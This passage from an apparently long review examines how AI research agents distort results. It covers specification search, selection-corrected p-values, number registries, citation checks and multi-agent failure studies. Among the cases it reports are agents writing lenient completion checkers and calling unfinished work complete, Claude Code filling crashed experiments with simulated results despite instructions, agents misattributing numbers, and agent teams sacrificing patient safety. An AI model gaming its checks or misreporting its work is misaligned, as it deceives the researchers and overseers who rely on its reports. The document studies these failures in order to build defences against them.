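2. Draw many random subsamples of the data and run the saved code on each. Sort them into a favourable group, where the p-value is u or smaller, and an unfavourable group, where it is larger.
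3. Start a fresh agent on a number of subsamples from each group, with the original prompt. Let it choose its own analysis, then ask whether that matches the original.
4. Calculate how often the agents chose the original analysis in the favourable group, a₁, and in the unfavourable group, a₀.
5. Multiply u by the selection multiplier, λ, which compares a₁ with the overall rate of choosing that analysis.

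If there is no effect, a proportion u of datasets will be favourable, so the overall rate is ua₁ + (1 − u)a₀ and the corrected p-value is

uλ = ua₁ / (ua₁ + (1 − u)a₀)

This is Bayes' rule. It gives the probability of a p-value of u or smaller among the datasets on which the agent would have chosen this analysis. If the results don't affect the choice, a₁ equals a₀, λ is 1, and the p-value is unchanged.

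In the minimum-wage exercise, GPT-6-Luna found that employment rose in New Jersey relative to Pennsylvania, with a p-value of 0.0252. Fresh agents chose the same analysis on 12.6% of the favourable subsamples and 7.2% of the unfavourable ones. That makes λ about 1.72 and the corrected p-value 0.0433. To allow for the limited number of replays, the researchers also calculated an upper bound of 0.052, just above the 0.05 threshold for significance.

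The subsamples contain no repeated rows. The bootstrap, a common alternative, draws rows with replacement, and an agent might notice the duplicates and react to them. In early trials, agents noticed that the documentation gave a different sample size from the data and spent time trying to reconcile the two. The researchers then updated the documentation for every replay.

Their tests compared how often GPT-6-Luna's own p-value and the corrected test were significant:

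| Data | Agent's own p-value | Corrected test | Test chosen in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated trials, no effect | 98.0% | 5.1% | About 5% |
| Published experiments, no effect | 97.1% | 5.9% | About 5% |
| Employment raised by 6.2 points | 100% | 49.5% | 78.8% |
| Employment raised by 9.6 points | 100% | 87.9% | 99.0% |

The correction removes nearly all the excess false positives, but it also misses many real effects of moderate size. Some of the improvement comes from a cautious default. The method treats a result as not significant when no replay chooses the original analysis in either group, which happened in 19 of 99 simulated trials. The outcome in those trials reveals little about how strong the evidence was.

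The mathematical guarantee holds for large samples and rests on several conditions:

- The researcher writes the prompt independently of the data and does not revise it after seeing results.
- The data consist of independent units, such as people or whole households. Time series and spatial data do not qualify.
- The agent's code is correct, it describes its analysis accurately, and it judges correctly whether two analyses match.
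- The p-value would have been valid had somebody chosen the analysis in advance.
- The agent's preference for favourable results is about as strong on the subsamples as on the full data, and the chance that it chooses the original analysis does not shrink towards zero as the data grow.

The condition about accurate descriptions is hard to meet because agents' reports often differ from their code. Gunsilius and colleagues suggest having a stronger model check the matches, and did so for the minimum-wage study. Open-ended prompts make the final condition harder to meet. In the simulated trials, agents chose the original analysis on only about 0.3% of the unfavourable subsamples. The method also assumes the test is valid, so it does not address confounding.

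For a whole pipeline, each replay would have to repeat every stage that influences the choice of analysis. At HLER's price of $0.80 to $1.50 a run, 240 replays would cost between $190 and $360, or less if they stopped before drafting. That is manageable, but replays can't reproduce the choices of a person who picks the question or steers the analysis after seeing results.

Miao and colleagues offer a different measure, the m-value. They have agents with varied beliefs produce thousands of analyses of the same data, discard those with major errors, and check how extreme the reported result is compared with the rest. A low m-value means few reasonable analyses give such an extreme answer. For the immigration question, 4,392 analyses remained, and the middle 95% ranged from strongly significant negative effects to significant positive ones.

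An m-value depends on which agents a result is compared with, so adding more extreme personas can make an extreme result look ordinary. A result can also be typical of what agents produce and still be partly a product of selection. GPT-6-Luna's finding that immigration goes with lower support for welfare had an m-value of 0.23, which is unremarkable, but replays showed that the agent was 2.42 times as likely to choose that analysis when its result was favourable. Correcting for this selection raised the p-value from 0.0123 to 0.0299.

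### Lock Before Reveal

Lock Before Reveal, a method for randomised experiments by He and colleagues, can also prevent the damage as the data come in. It divides the participants into batches, and the agent must fix its analysis of each batch before it sees that batch's treatment assignments and outcomes. The agent can then use those results to change how it analyses later batches, but not the batch they came from.

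The agent had less freedom in these experiments than in the employment trials. The outcome measure was already chosen, and the agent searched for background information that predicted it, such as how many orders a customer had placed in the previous 90 days. Accounting for good predictors removes noise from the estimated effect.

The method gives each participant a score that estimates the treatment's effect on that person:

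score = m₁ − m₀ + A(Y − m₁)/e − (1 − A)(Y − m₀)/(1 − e)

Here m₁ and m₀ are the participant's predicted outcomes with and without treatment, Y is the actual outcome, A is 1 if the participant was treated and 0 otherwise, and e is the known probability of treatment.

Suppose a person's outcome would be 10 with treatment and 7 without, a true effect of 3, but the model wrongly predicts 8 in both cases. A fair coin decides whether they get the treatment, so the probability of treatment, e, is 0.5. If they get it, the score is (10 − 8)/0.5 = 4. If they don't, the score is −(7 − 8)/0.5 = 2. The two scores are equally likely, so the average is 3, which equals the true effect even though both predictions were wrong.

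That average is correct only if the predictions would have been the same whichever way the coin fell. An agent that has already seen the batch can pick predictors because they enlarge the effect, which makes the predictions depend on the coin tosses. Locking the predictions first prevents this, so each batch's estimate is unbiased, and so is the overall average, however the agent searched between batches.

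To test the rule, He and colleagues randomly assigned an imaginary treatment in real data, including Amazon reviews and Formula 1 results. Eleven language models each analysed 240 of these zero-effect experiments over ten rounds and told a product team whether the effect was significant.

| When the agent chose its analysis | False positives |
|---|---|
| After searching on all the data | 11.1% |
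| Before each batch was revealed | 6.8% |
| Before seeing any results | 7.5% |

Ten independent tests would have given a false-positive rate of 40%. The rate of 11.1% is presumably lower because the analyses shared an outcome and participants and differed only in their adjustments. With Lock Before Reveal, the rate was no higher than for an analysis chosen without any search, so something other than the search probably explains the remaining excess over 5%. When the researchers reran the programs proposed under the rule on the complete data and reported the most significant result, the rate rose again to between 8.8% and 12.1%, depending on the model.

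An older solution is to search on one part of the data and test on the rest. This is valid but wastes data. When He and colleagues set aside three of the ten batches for the search, the estimates were less precise than with no adjustment. Lock Before Reveal uses every batch for both searching and testing, and its confidence intervals, the ranges of plausible values around an estimate, were 17% to 19% narrower than with the split.

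The proof requires random assignment with known probabilities. Nobody assigned schooling at random to the women in the China Health and Nutrition Survey, so the coin-toss argument does not apply there. Splitting the data is still possible for such surveys.

### Preregistration for language-model analyses

Researchers have long used preregistration to address specification search. They publish the hypothesis and analysis plan before collecting the data, which makes the plan credible because they had no results to tailor it to.

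That reasoning fails when a language model produces the data. A researcher might use one to judge from food diaries whether people ate less after an intervention. If the first prompt shows no effect, the researcher can reword it and rerun it within minutes, then preregister whichever version showed one. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a way to keep the result unknown until after registration. The researcher settles the prompt, settings and analysis on current models, then registers them along with a rule for which future models qualify. The result that counts comes from the first qualifying model released afterwards.

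The study tested this on two tasks with known answers. In one, models looked for AI-written text in peer reviews from 2020, before AI writing tools were widely available. In the other, they compared food diaries from two consecutive days with no intervention between them. The study used 20 models and 11 combinations of prompts and settings, and counted a result as false when the rate was at least 3 percentage points above the true rate. A combination that produced a false result on one model did not produce one on the next model in 73.9% of cases on the first task and 72.7% on the second.

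Thomas and colleagues also preregistered their own experiment. Six of the seven combinations that had misled the previous model did not mislead the first eligible model to appear. The protection is substantial but incomplete, since about a quarter of the false results in the larger comparison carried over. The 3-point threshold is also loose, because a difference on the food diaries would have had to reach 9 points to be statistically significant.

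The protocol covers language models that label or measure data, but it does not help when an agent chooses regressions for a survey that has been public for years, because a new model would still be analyzing the same old data. The nearest equivalent is to fix the specification before the agent can see how the outcome relates to the supposed cause. Gunsilius and colleagues accept that a fully specified prompt would keep the agent from selecting, but note that it also gives up the flexibility that makes agents useful. Agents will rarely wait to look at the data on their own. In the minimum-wage study, 94% inspected it within the first tenth of their run, so the pipeline has to withhold the results, for example with a gate before estimation.

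HLER's question agent reads a data profile that includes correlations, so it can favour questions whose answers already look promising. A profile limited to missing values and each variable's distribution would probably prevent most infeasible questions without revealing the answers.

Well-known datasets are harder to protect because the results may have been in a model's training data. In pilot runs for Bertran and colleagues' many-analyst study, some agents recalled the published findings on referees instead of analysing the data. A plan written by such a model is not blind to the results, even if the pipeline has withheld the data.

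## Wrong numbers, invented references and overstated conclusions in the written paper

An agent can choose a sound analysis, run it correctly and still misreport it in the paper. Suppose a pipeline trains an image classifier, and the final run logs a test accuracy of 0.871. The draft might report 0.954, which no run produced, or 0.912, which came from an earlier pilot run. It might cite an article that does not exist. It might also report 0.871 correctly but conclude that the method works for images in general, although the experiment covered one small dataset.

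Each defect needs its own check. A search of the agent's files may catch the 0.954 but not the 0.912, which appears in them. A search of a bibliographic database can reveal that the article was invented. Neither search will flag the conclusion as too broad.

### How often papers fail an integrity check

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of whether agents report their own work accurately. Ten scientists, mostly current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. Nine agents attempted all 15. For each one, they received the original paper with its code and data, and a list of every condition the new paper had to meet, including that its numbers must be traceable to the logs. They had no time limit, and the researchers relaunched them up to five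 times to improve their work.

GPT-6-Astra, an OpenAI model, then graded each paper four times against its code and logs. Only 21 of the 135 submissions passed every integrity criterion. Of those, eleven came from GPT-6-Astra itself, six from GPT-5.6-Sol and four from Claude Opus 5.5. None of the other six agents' submissions passed, and no submission from any agent met all of the scientists' conditions.

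| Integrity problem | Submissions affected, out of 135 |
|---|---|
| Paper and code do not match | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the recorded evidence | 85 |
| Paper describes work as done that was not done | 68 |
| Held-out data used during development | 23 |
| Misleading comparisons or conclusions | 21 |
| Baseline results misreported | 15 |
| Hard-coded results presented as computed | 2 |

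A small mistake can lead an agent to report unfinished work as complete. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of functions at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. The agent then wrote a completion checker that took its list of runs from the launch script instead of the plan. The checker reported 41 of 41 runs complete, and the agent relied on that result in later reviews. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 submissions and found overly lenient checks in 58.

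The pass rate is low partly because each submission had to meet every one of its integrity criteria, which averaged about 18. If the threshold had been 90% of the criteria, 31 submissions would have passed.

The figure of 21 also depends on the judge and is much less certain than the ranking. In *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 regraded 30 of the submissions with the same criteria and passed 12, whereas the original judge had passed 6. It reversed 7 of the 24 failures and 1 of the 6 passes, and nobody has settled which judge was right in those cases. Both judges found the fewest problems in the papers by OpenAI's agents, so their lead is unlikely to be due to favouritism by the original judge, an OpenAI model.

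### What the wrong numbers turn out to be

A failed integrity check doesn't show whether an agent made something up, so Alfaqeeh and colleagues went back to the individual criteria in the original judge's verdicts. The judge had found that paper and code disagreed in 52% of the cases checked for this, that numbers couldn't be traced in 38%, and that values were hard-coded in 1%. In typical failures, one paper reported 400 rounds of training where the logs showed 320, and another reported ten random seeds when the agent had run nine.

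The judge also recorded selective reporting in only 5% of cases. This is weak evidence that the problem is rare, because a finished paper shows little sign of it and auditors often miss it even when they have the logs.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues then labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. They excluded 45 that were settings or extraction errors, which left 211 reported results. Of these, 158 traced to the right source, 47 appeared in the agent's files only as some other quantity, and 6 appeared nowhere. After adjusting for how they had drawn the sample, they estimate that 81% of the unsupported numbers were in the files but came from the wrong source.

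| Reported in the paper | Where the value occurs in the files |
|---|---|
| Error of the proposed method, 0.045 | Standard deviation from a different run |
| Fidelity of the proposed method, 0.9992 | Result of the unconstrained baseline |
| Mean error over three seeds | Result of a single seed, or a different error measure |
| Overhead multiplier, 1.57 | A timing line, 1.57 seconds |
| Encoder result, 0.1000 | A configuration setting |

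Two members of the research team assigned the labels. They agreed on 45 of the 48 numbers that both examined, though only after one of them had corrected four labels that broke the written rules.

A larger uncertainty is that a number can match something by chance, since an agent's result files may hold thousands of values. Alfaqeeh and colleagues deliberately altered the last digits of reported numbers, and 88% of the altered numbers still matched an entry somewhere in the files. An invented number would therefore often look like a real one from the wrong source. The multiplier that matched only a timing line may be such a case. Chance is a less likely explanation when a baseline's result appears in place of the proposed method's. The 81% is best read as an upper estimate of the share of unsupported numbers that were real results the agent misplaced.

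The six missing numbers were not necessarily invented either. Some came from earlier literature, and the agent may have calculated others while writing without saving them. "Fabrication" implies that a number was made up, which can rarely be established from these files. "Unsupported" is a safer word for the whole group, and "misattributed" fits most of it. Both kinds of error mislead readers, but fixing misattribution requires a firm link between each number and its run, while preventing invention requires stopping an agent that has no result to report.

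### Real output from made-up data

An agent can also fabricate the data behind the numbers it reports. In *MLR-Bench*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) gave ten machine-learning research tasks to Claude Code running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In eight of them, the reported results came from synthetic or placeholder data instead of the experiment. This usually happened after a crash or when a software package was missing. The agent then generated plausible results to fill the gap, even when its instructions explicitly prohibited this.

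Human reviewers caught some cases by reading only the paper. One reviewer noticed that random sampling should have scored about 0.5, but the paper reported 0.65. The automated judge caught more because it could also read the code.

If a script simulates an experiment and saves the output, every number in the paper may trace to a results file. Under Alfaqeeh and colleagues' labels, these numbers would be traceable, even though the agent fabricated them earlier by replacing the data with simulated output.

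Only 2 of the 135 submissions in the 2026 benchmark contained hard-coded results, which suggests that newer agents fake results less often. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different tasks, judges and definitions, and simulated data is a broader category than hard-coded values.

### A registry that blocks unmatched numbers

The most direct defence is to let the paper contain only numbers that the experiments produced. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoResearchClaw*, describe a 23-stage pipeline that does this with a registry:

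1. As the experiments run, the program records every value they produce. It stores the mean, the standard deviation and the result of each random seed separately for each experimental condition.
2. Before drafting starts, the program builds the results tables from the registry and puts them in the writing agent's prompt. The agent can read the registry but cannot change it.
3. After drafting, a verifier extracts every number from the text and looks for it in the registry under the relevant condition.
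4. An unmatched number in the abstract, experiments or results section causes the program to reject the document. Elsewhere, a visible placeholder replaces the number.

Matching numbers by condition is stricter than searching all the files, because it catches a baseline's accuracy reported as the new method's: the value is in the registry, but under a different condition. A standard deviation reported as a mean could still pass, because both belong to the same condition. Numbers derived during writing, such as a percentage improvement, can also fail the check, since the registry has no entry for them unless code calculated them first.

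Liu and colleagues ran the pipeline on ten topics with and without verification, keeping the best of three attempts each time. Five papers reached the acceptance score without verification, compared with three with it. A manual audit found that three of those five contained values that did not appear in any record of the experiments. It found no such values in the papers from the full system. Ten topics is a small sample, but the result shows that a quality score can rise when verification is removed.

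The registry also changes what happens after a failed experiment. Of 70 other runs with varying amounts of human involvement, 13 produced no valid paper. Eleven of those stopped at the drafting stage, because the pipeline does not write a paper without usable results. The causes included missing software, datasets that failed to load and designs too large for the budget. In Chen and colleagues' tasks, Claude Code simulated results when it hit similar problems, so stopping is an improvement.

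### Checking which result a number belongs to

A registry has to be part of the pipeline from the start. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that works afterwards, on a finished paper and the agent's files. It contains no language model, so the same files always give the same verdict:

1. Extract each number that has a decimal point, percent sign or exponent and at least two significant digits. Save the words around it or, in a table, the row label, column header and caption.
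2. Index every value in the result files and logs, together with the labels and file names that identify it. Leave out the paper, the code and the agent's notes, because a number there is no evidence that an experiment produced it.
3. Find the entries that round to the reported number, ignoring large blocks of raw data.
4. Score how well the words around the number match the words attached to each entry, and keep the best score.
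5. Repeat the scoring for up to ten nearby decoy values. If the number is 0.4583, the decoys run from 0.4573 to 0.4593.
6. Certify the number if its score is at least 0.12 and beats every decoy.

With C as the set of words around the number and E as the set attached to the entry, the score is

score = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|)

The numerator counts the shared words. The denominator lowers the score of long, generic labels that overlap with everything.

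In the example of the image classifier, suppose the draft gives the pilot result as the final one: "The proposed classifier reaches a test accuracy of 0.912." Leaving out the short function words, C is *proposed*, *classifier*, *reaches*, *test* and *accuracy*. The files contain two relevant entries:

| Label in the files | Value |
|---|---|
| final, classifier, test, accuracy | 0.8714 |
| pilot, sweep, val, acc | 0.9120 |

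A presence check only tests whether 0.912 appears in the files. It does, so the number passes. The provenance check compares the sentence with the label on the matching entry. They share no words, so the score is 0 and the checker does not certify the number. If the draft had given 0.871, three words would have matched out of six distinct words in total. The score would have been 3/(√6 × √5), or about 0.55, and the checker would have certified the number as long as no decoy scored as high.

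The outcome depends on good labels. If the pilot entry's label had been *pilot, test, accuracy*, two words would have matched, the score would have been about 0.37, and the checker would have certified the wrong number. A registry that treats the pilot as a separate condition would be better at catching this error.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues compared three methods on the 211 hand-labelled results. One was Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the human labellers.

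| Method | Traceable numbers accepted | Unsupported numbers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Value appears anywhere in the files | 100% | 94% |
| Provenance checker | 49% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95% | 36% |

The checker certified 85 numbers, and 78 of them were traceable. However, it certifies only about 23% of the results in a paper, after correcting for the extra certified numbers deliberately included in the sample. Most uncertified numbers are also traceable. In the submissions that Alfaqeeh and colleagues held back for the final test, 19 of 31 were, so treating an uncertified number as false would be wrong more often than right. A sensible arrangement is to accept the numbers the checker certifies, use a language model to sort the rest, and send the doubtful cases to a person.

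Across 99 submissions, the checker certified an average of 76% of the numbers in GPT-6-Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6-Sol's. The other seven agents averaged between 8% and 17%. Claude Opus 5.5 stands out because it met about 90% of the integrity criteria but had only 14% of its numbers certified. The judge applied only two or three criteria about numbers to each paper, so it may have checked the headline results, which were mostly right, and missed numbers elsewhere that were harder to trace. Alfaqeeh and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis because they did not label enough of that agent's papers to test it.

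Outsiders can run such a check only if developers publish the files. Ding and colleagues found that 83% of 24 research systems released their code, but only 38% released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

### References that do not exist

A language model can easily write a plausible citation to a paper that does not exist. Chen and colleagues ran their own pipeline, MLR-Agent, to completion on ten tasks and found nonexistent references in the papers from five of them. They suspect the cause was the pipeline's literature search tool, which relied on a language model with web access.

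Invented references have also reached the published literature, presumably in large part because researchers now write with AI tools. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) summarises a *Lancet* study of about 2.5 million biomedical papers. In that study, one paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference in 2023, rising to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026.

Computing research shows the same rise. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined every paper from three leading language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 papers contained at least one invented reference, and half of those papers came from the most recent conference. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed 3 invented references in the 2025 proceedings of the main US conference on computing education and 17 in the 2026 proceedings.

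These rates are hard to measure because checking errors can outnumber the fakes. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) corrects its first version, which had reported that 17% of references in 50 surveys of language-model research were problematic. Most of that 17% came from mistakes in extracting and classifying the references. The corrected fabrication rate is about 0.14%, or 14 fakes in 10,000 references. A tool that wrongly flagged 1% of the genuine ones would raise about 100 false alarms, so most of its warnings would be wrong. *Testing Our Foundations* started with 464 suspicious references and confirmed 30.

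AutoResearchClaw checks references before it finishes a paper. It looks up the DOI, a publication's permanent identifier, in the Crossref registry, then searches for a similar title in OpenAlex, an open research index. Next it looks up any identifier from the preprint server arXiv, and finally it tries Semantic Scholar, another index. A language model then judges whether the reference is relevant and classifies it as verified, suspicious or hallucinated. The program deletes references classified as hallucinated.

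Several kinds of bad reference can survive this:

- The fakes in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* combined pieces of real publications, and a search for similar titles may match one of the pieces.
- Some invented references have entered the indexes. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) found that a growing share already appear in Google Scholar, so a match there does not establish that a work exists.
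- A real article may not support the sentence that cites it.

Deleting a fake reference leaves the claim it was supposed to support in the paper without a source. Liu and colleagues audited 20 finished papers and found a few places where the program had removed a citation but kept the sentence, with a gap where the citation had been. A better rule would be to send the sentence back for a new source or delete it too.

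A paper can cite real and relevant works and still show poor scholarship. In Lee and colleagues' study, one scientist objected that an agent's paper summarised earlier work without explaining how that work motivated the new method. The automated judge had rated the same discussion as substantive because it contained the expected comparisons.

### Conclusions stronger than the estimate

A paper can also overstate its findings when every number and reference is correct. Suppose a regression on rural Chinese women estimates that each additional year of schooling is associated with a 4 percentage point higher chance of skilled work, with a 95% confidence interval from −1 to 9 points, and the abstract concludes that education gets women better jobs. That conclusion is too strong because the interval includes zero, so the data are compatible with no association, and any association may not be causal.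 The sample also covers only rural women in one country. A registry check would still accept the estimate and interval, because both came from the regression.

Lee and colleagues' judge found misleading comparisons or conclusions in 21 of the 135 submissions. The true number may be higher because the criteria focused on whether the papers matched the recorded work. In the immigration study, a prompt asking for supporting results changed Claude Code's verdicts far more than its estimates.

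Software can catch some overstated conclusions by comparing a claimed effect with its confidence interval, or by applying a decision rule that the researchers fixed in advance. Deciding whether the design justifies a causal claim, or how far a result extends beyond the sample, requires judgement. AutoResearchClaw leaves these decisions to three agents that debate the results before drafting and a fourth that separates supported claims from unsupported ones.

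Automated judgement seems to get worse as questions depend less on explicit conditions. Lee and colleagues compared their automated judge with the scientists who had set the problems. The judge agreed with the scientists on all 41 points about whether a paper had met its stated goal. Among the scientists' remarks that the criteria covered, it agreed with 83% of those about major weaknesses and 64% of those about scientific quality and impact.

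### Correct numbers from a bad design

None of these checks can determine whether an experiment was worth reporting. For example, AutoResearchClaw ran a study to find out which of eight cross-validation methods works best with small samples. Cross-validation estimates how well a model will perform on new data by repeatedly holding out part of a dataset. The study reported exactly zero bias and zero variance for all eight methods, so it could not distinguish between them.

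The zeros were real measurements recorded in the registry, and the draft passed because its numbers matched them. Another part of the pipeline had detected that the conditions were identical and issued a warning, but the run continued.

Confounding is even harder to detect. If it biases the estimated effect of schooling on jobs, the same wrong estimate will appear in the log, the registry and the paper, so comparing them will not reveal the error.

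## How errors pass between agents and why agent reviewers miss them

A paper is sound only if every stage behind it was sound, so small failure rates add up. HLER's current version has eight roles. If each succeeded with probability s, and their failures were independent, a whole run would succeed with probability s⁸. Zhu and colleagues found critical failures in 72% of unconstrained runs. For eight independent stages to fail that often, each would have to succeed about 85% of the time:

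s = (1 − 0.72)^(1/8) ≈ 0.85

For the constrained runs, which failed 16% of the time, the same calculation gives about 98%. An agent that is right 85% of the time might seem competent when tested alone, but a chain of eight such agents would fail on most runs.

In a real pipeline, later agents build on earlier agents' output, so the stages are not independent. If the question agent picks a question the data cannot answer, the study will fail however well the other agents work. One stage that succeeded 28% of the time, followed by seven perfect ones, would produce the same 72% failure rate, so the overall rate doesn't show which stage needs fixing.

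A second reviewer helps less when it shares the first one's blind spots. Suppose each reviewer catches 80% of errors. Two reviewers with unrelated blind spots would together miss 4%, but two copies of one model that overlook the same errors would still miss 20%. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem monoculture collapse. It also lists cascading failures, in which one agent's error spreads through the others, and conformity bias, in which agents reinforce each other's mistakes instead of judging independently.

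### What goes wrong in multi-agent systems

The most widely used catalogue of these failures is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which sorts fourteen failure modes into three groups. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) develops the taxonomy from a close reading of 150 traces, the step-by-step records of runs, and then applies it to more than 1,600 traces from seven multi-agent frameworks.

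| Group | Share of failures | Most common modes |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not recognising when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task specification (11.8%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Acting against the agent's own stated reasoning (13.2%), drifting from the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%) |
| Verification | 23.5% | Approving wrong output (9.1%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

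Most of these shares come from *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which presents them as rates for its own agents. They match the figures Hayes gives for MAST on the news site Forkast. The 12.4% also comes from Hayes. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that an earlier version of MAST, based on just over 200 traces, put the three groups at 42%, 37% and 21%.

The group names can mislead, because a lone agent can also repeat steps, drift from its task or act against its own reasoning. Withholding information from another agent and ignoring another agent's input do require a second agent, but together they account for only 2.7% of failures. Within the verification group, agents approved wrong output slightly more often than they checked too little, so adding a checker may not help much if it checks poorly.

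The traces came from programming, mathematics and general-purpose tasks, and a research pipeline might have a different mix of failures. In a passage quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), Cemri and colleagues argue that better models alone will not remove these failures, because even capable individuals fail in a badly designed organisation.

### Debates that settle on a wrong answer

Some pipelines try to catch errors by having agents debate, as AutoResearchClaw does before it drafts a paper. In a typical debate, several agents answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own over several rounds. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports on 7,300 tasks run this way, on subjects from medicine to finance. The agents got 3,543 wrong, and the researchers classified the 3,211 failures that lasted more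 than one round.

A debate could have several faults. In 94.9% of failed debates, the agents did not recover from a mistake or take up a correction, and in 83.4% something went wrong with how they reached agreement. To find out which faults matter, Pitre and colleagues compared failed debates with 500 that ended correctly. A language model labelled the errors without being told the outcome.

| Fault | Successful debates | Failed debates |
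|---|---|---|
| Reasoning error | 35% | 35% |
| Misuse of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Agreeing too early | 20% | 71% |
| Keeping a wrong framing of the problem | 8% | 60% |
| Any failure to recover | 37% | 94% |

Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups. The difference in recovery is partly true by definition, since a debate that starts with a mistake and ends correctly must have recovered. The figures for early agreement are more informative. Agents that had agreed too early were 2.8 times as likely as expected to later ignore a tool's output. The riskiest round was the second, when agents first saw each other's answers.

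Giving the agents a search tool cut the failure rate on two sets of multi-step questions from 74.6% to 36.4%. Increasing the team from three agents to seven reduced reasoning errors but made the group suppress correct minority answers more often, and the overall failure rate did not fall significantly. Assigning explicit roles had no detectable effect, which is a reason to doubt that job titles such as "Postdoc" add expertise.

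Teams whose agents all used the same model communicated more smoothly than mixed teams but recovered from errors less often, as one would expect if the agents tend to miss the same errors. All the models were open-weight and some were very small, so stronger models may behave differently.

### When no agent owns the result

An error can also survive because no agent takes responsibility for it. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared a single coding agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. The manager divided the work into eight modules, one for each coder.

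One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. It could not do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating the 27 needed to reach 95% would bring the average to at least $1,445. The researchers measured which goal the agents sacrificed.

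With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less for the two weaker models. On a second task, recommending news articles without promoting misinformation, the gap was smallest for Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and ranged from 12 to 17 points for the other models. Testing a model alone, or in a team on one task, is therefore a poor way to predict how a team of its copies will do on a different task.

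Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. They had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, whether any had noticed harm to patients, and whether any had tried to fix it. In the sepsis task, the single agent's average advantage across models was 24.1 points. It fell to 18.4 after accounting for testing, to 16.8 after also accounting for noticing the harm, and to 3.9 after also accounting for trying to fix it.

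Those three behaviours account for 84% of the gap, and more than half of the gap disappears only at the last step. Coders who saw a problem outside their own module often ignored it, explained it away or left it to another agent. The evidence is correlational, because nobody randomly assigned agents to run tests. The evidence was also weaker on the news task, where the three behaviours accounted for part of the gap consistently for only one model.

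The researchers tried several remedies on the sepsis task:

| Change | Gain over the original team | Share of gain explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 points | 84% |
| Group chat | 12.5 points, not significant | 74% |
| Safety lead | 26.4 points | 76% |
| Safety document | 15.2 points | 6% |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 points | 62% |

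Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. The study tried dedicated reviewers, coders reviewing one another, and the manager reviewing everyone. It tested each arrangement with ordinary instructions and with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. The reviews probably fell short because each covered one coder's submission, while the harm came from the assembled program. Reviewers could ask for changes, but none was responsible for making the whole program work.

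The manager appointed one coder as the safety lead, to make sure the finished system met the safety goal, and let it change any coder's files. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the system's safety and could fix problems anywhere did not close the gap, so the difference seems to come from naming one agent.

The manager wrote the safety document, which set out the safety requirements, before dividing the work, and every coder received a copy. Agents with the document apparently made more cautious choices within their own modules, but they did not test more or notice more harm. The lead alone was effective with three of the five models and uneven with the other two. On the sepsis task, only the lead and the document together reliably brought teams back to the single agent's level. On the news task, teams with both still fell 8 points short with Opus 4.6.

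A low score here partly reflected a choice to put cost ahead of safety, which is different from making a mistake in a regression. But research pipelines divide work in the same way, and often no agent is responsible for checking whether the finished paper's conclusion holds. In AutoResearchClaw's study of cross-validation methods, one component warned that the experimental conditions were identical, but the run continued.

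### One agent with the same tools

If handing work between agents creates these problems, a single agent might do just as well. Many published comparisons can't show whether this is true because they also give the team more computing, more tool calls or more text to read. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, therefore kept the model, tools and prompt template the same while organising agents in five ways to forecast 100 real events. No two arrangements differed significantly after correction for multiple testing, although 100 questions is too few to rule out modest differences.

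*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gave a single agent and multi-agent systems the same limit on thinking tokens, the text a model generates while reasoning. Across three model families and five multi-agent designs, the single agent did as well or better on questions that required combining several facts, except when a model had become bad enough at using the information in its context.

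Results on practical work are similar. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) compared a single agent with a planner and executor pair that had the same model and tools, on 729 tasks involving business software.

| Model | Arrangement | Success rate | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | One agent | 72.7% | $0.56 | 53 seconds |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Planner and executor | 74.8% | $0.80 | 92 seconds |
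| Claude Opus 4.6 | One agent | 78.7% | $1.22 | 77 seconds |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Planner and executor | 78.8% | $1.41 | 119 seconds |

The weaker model gained about two points from the division of labour, and the stronger one gained almost nothing.

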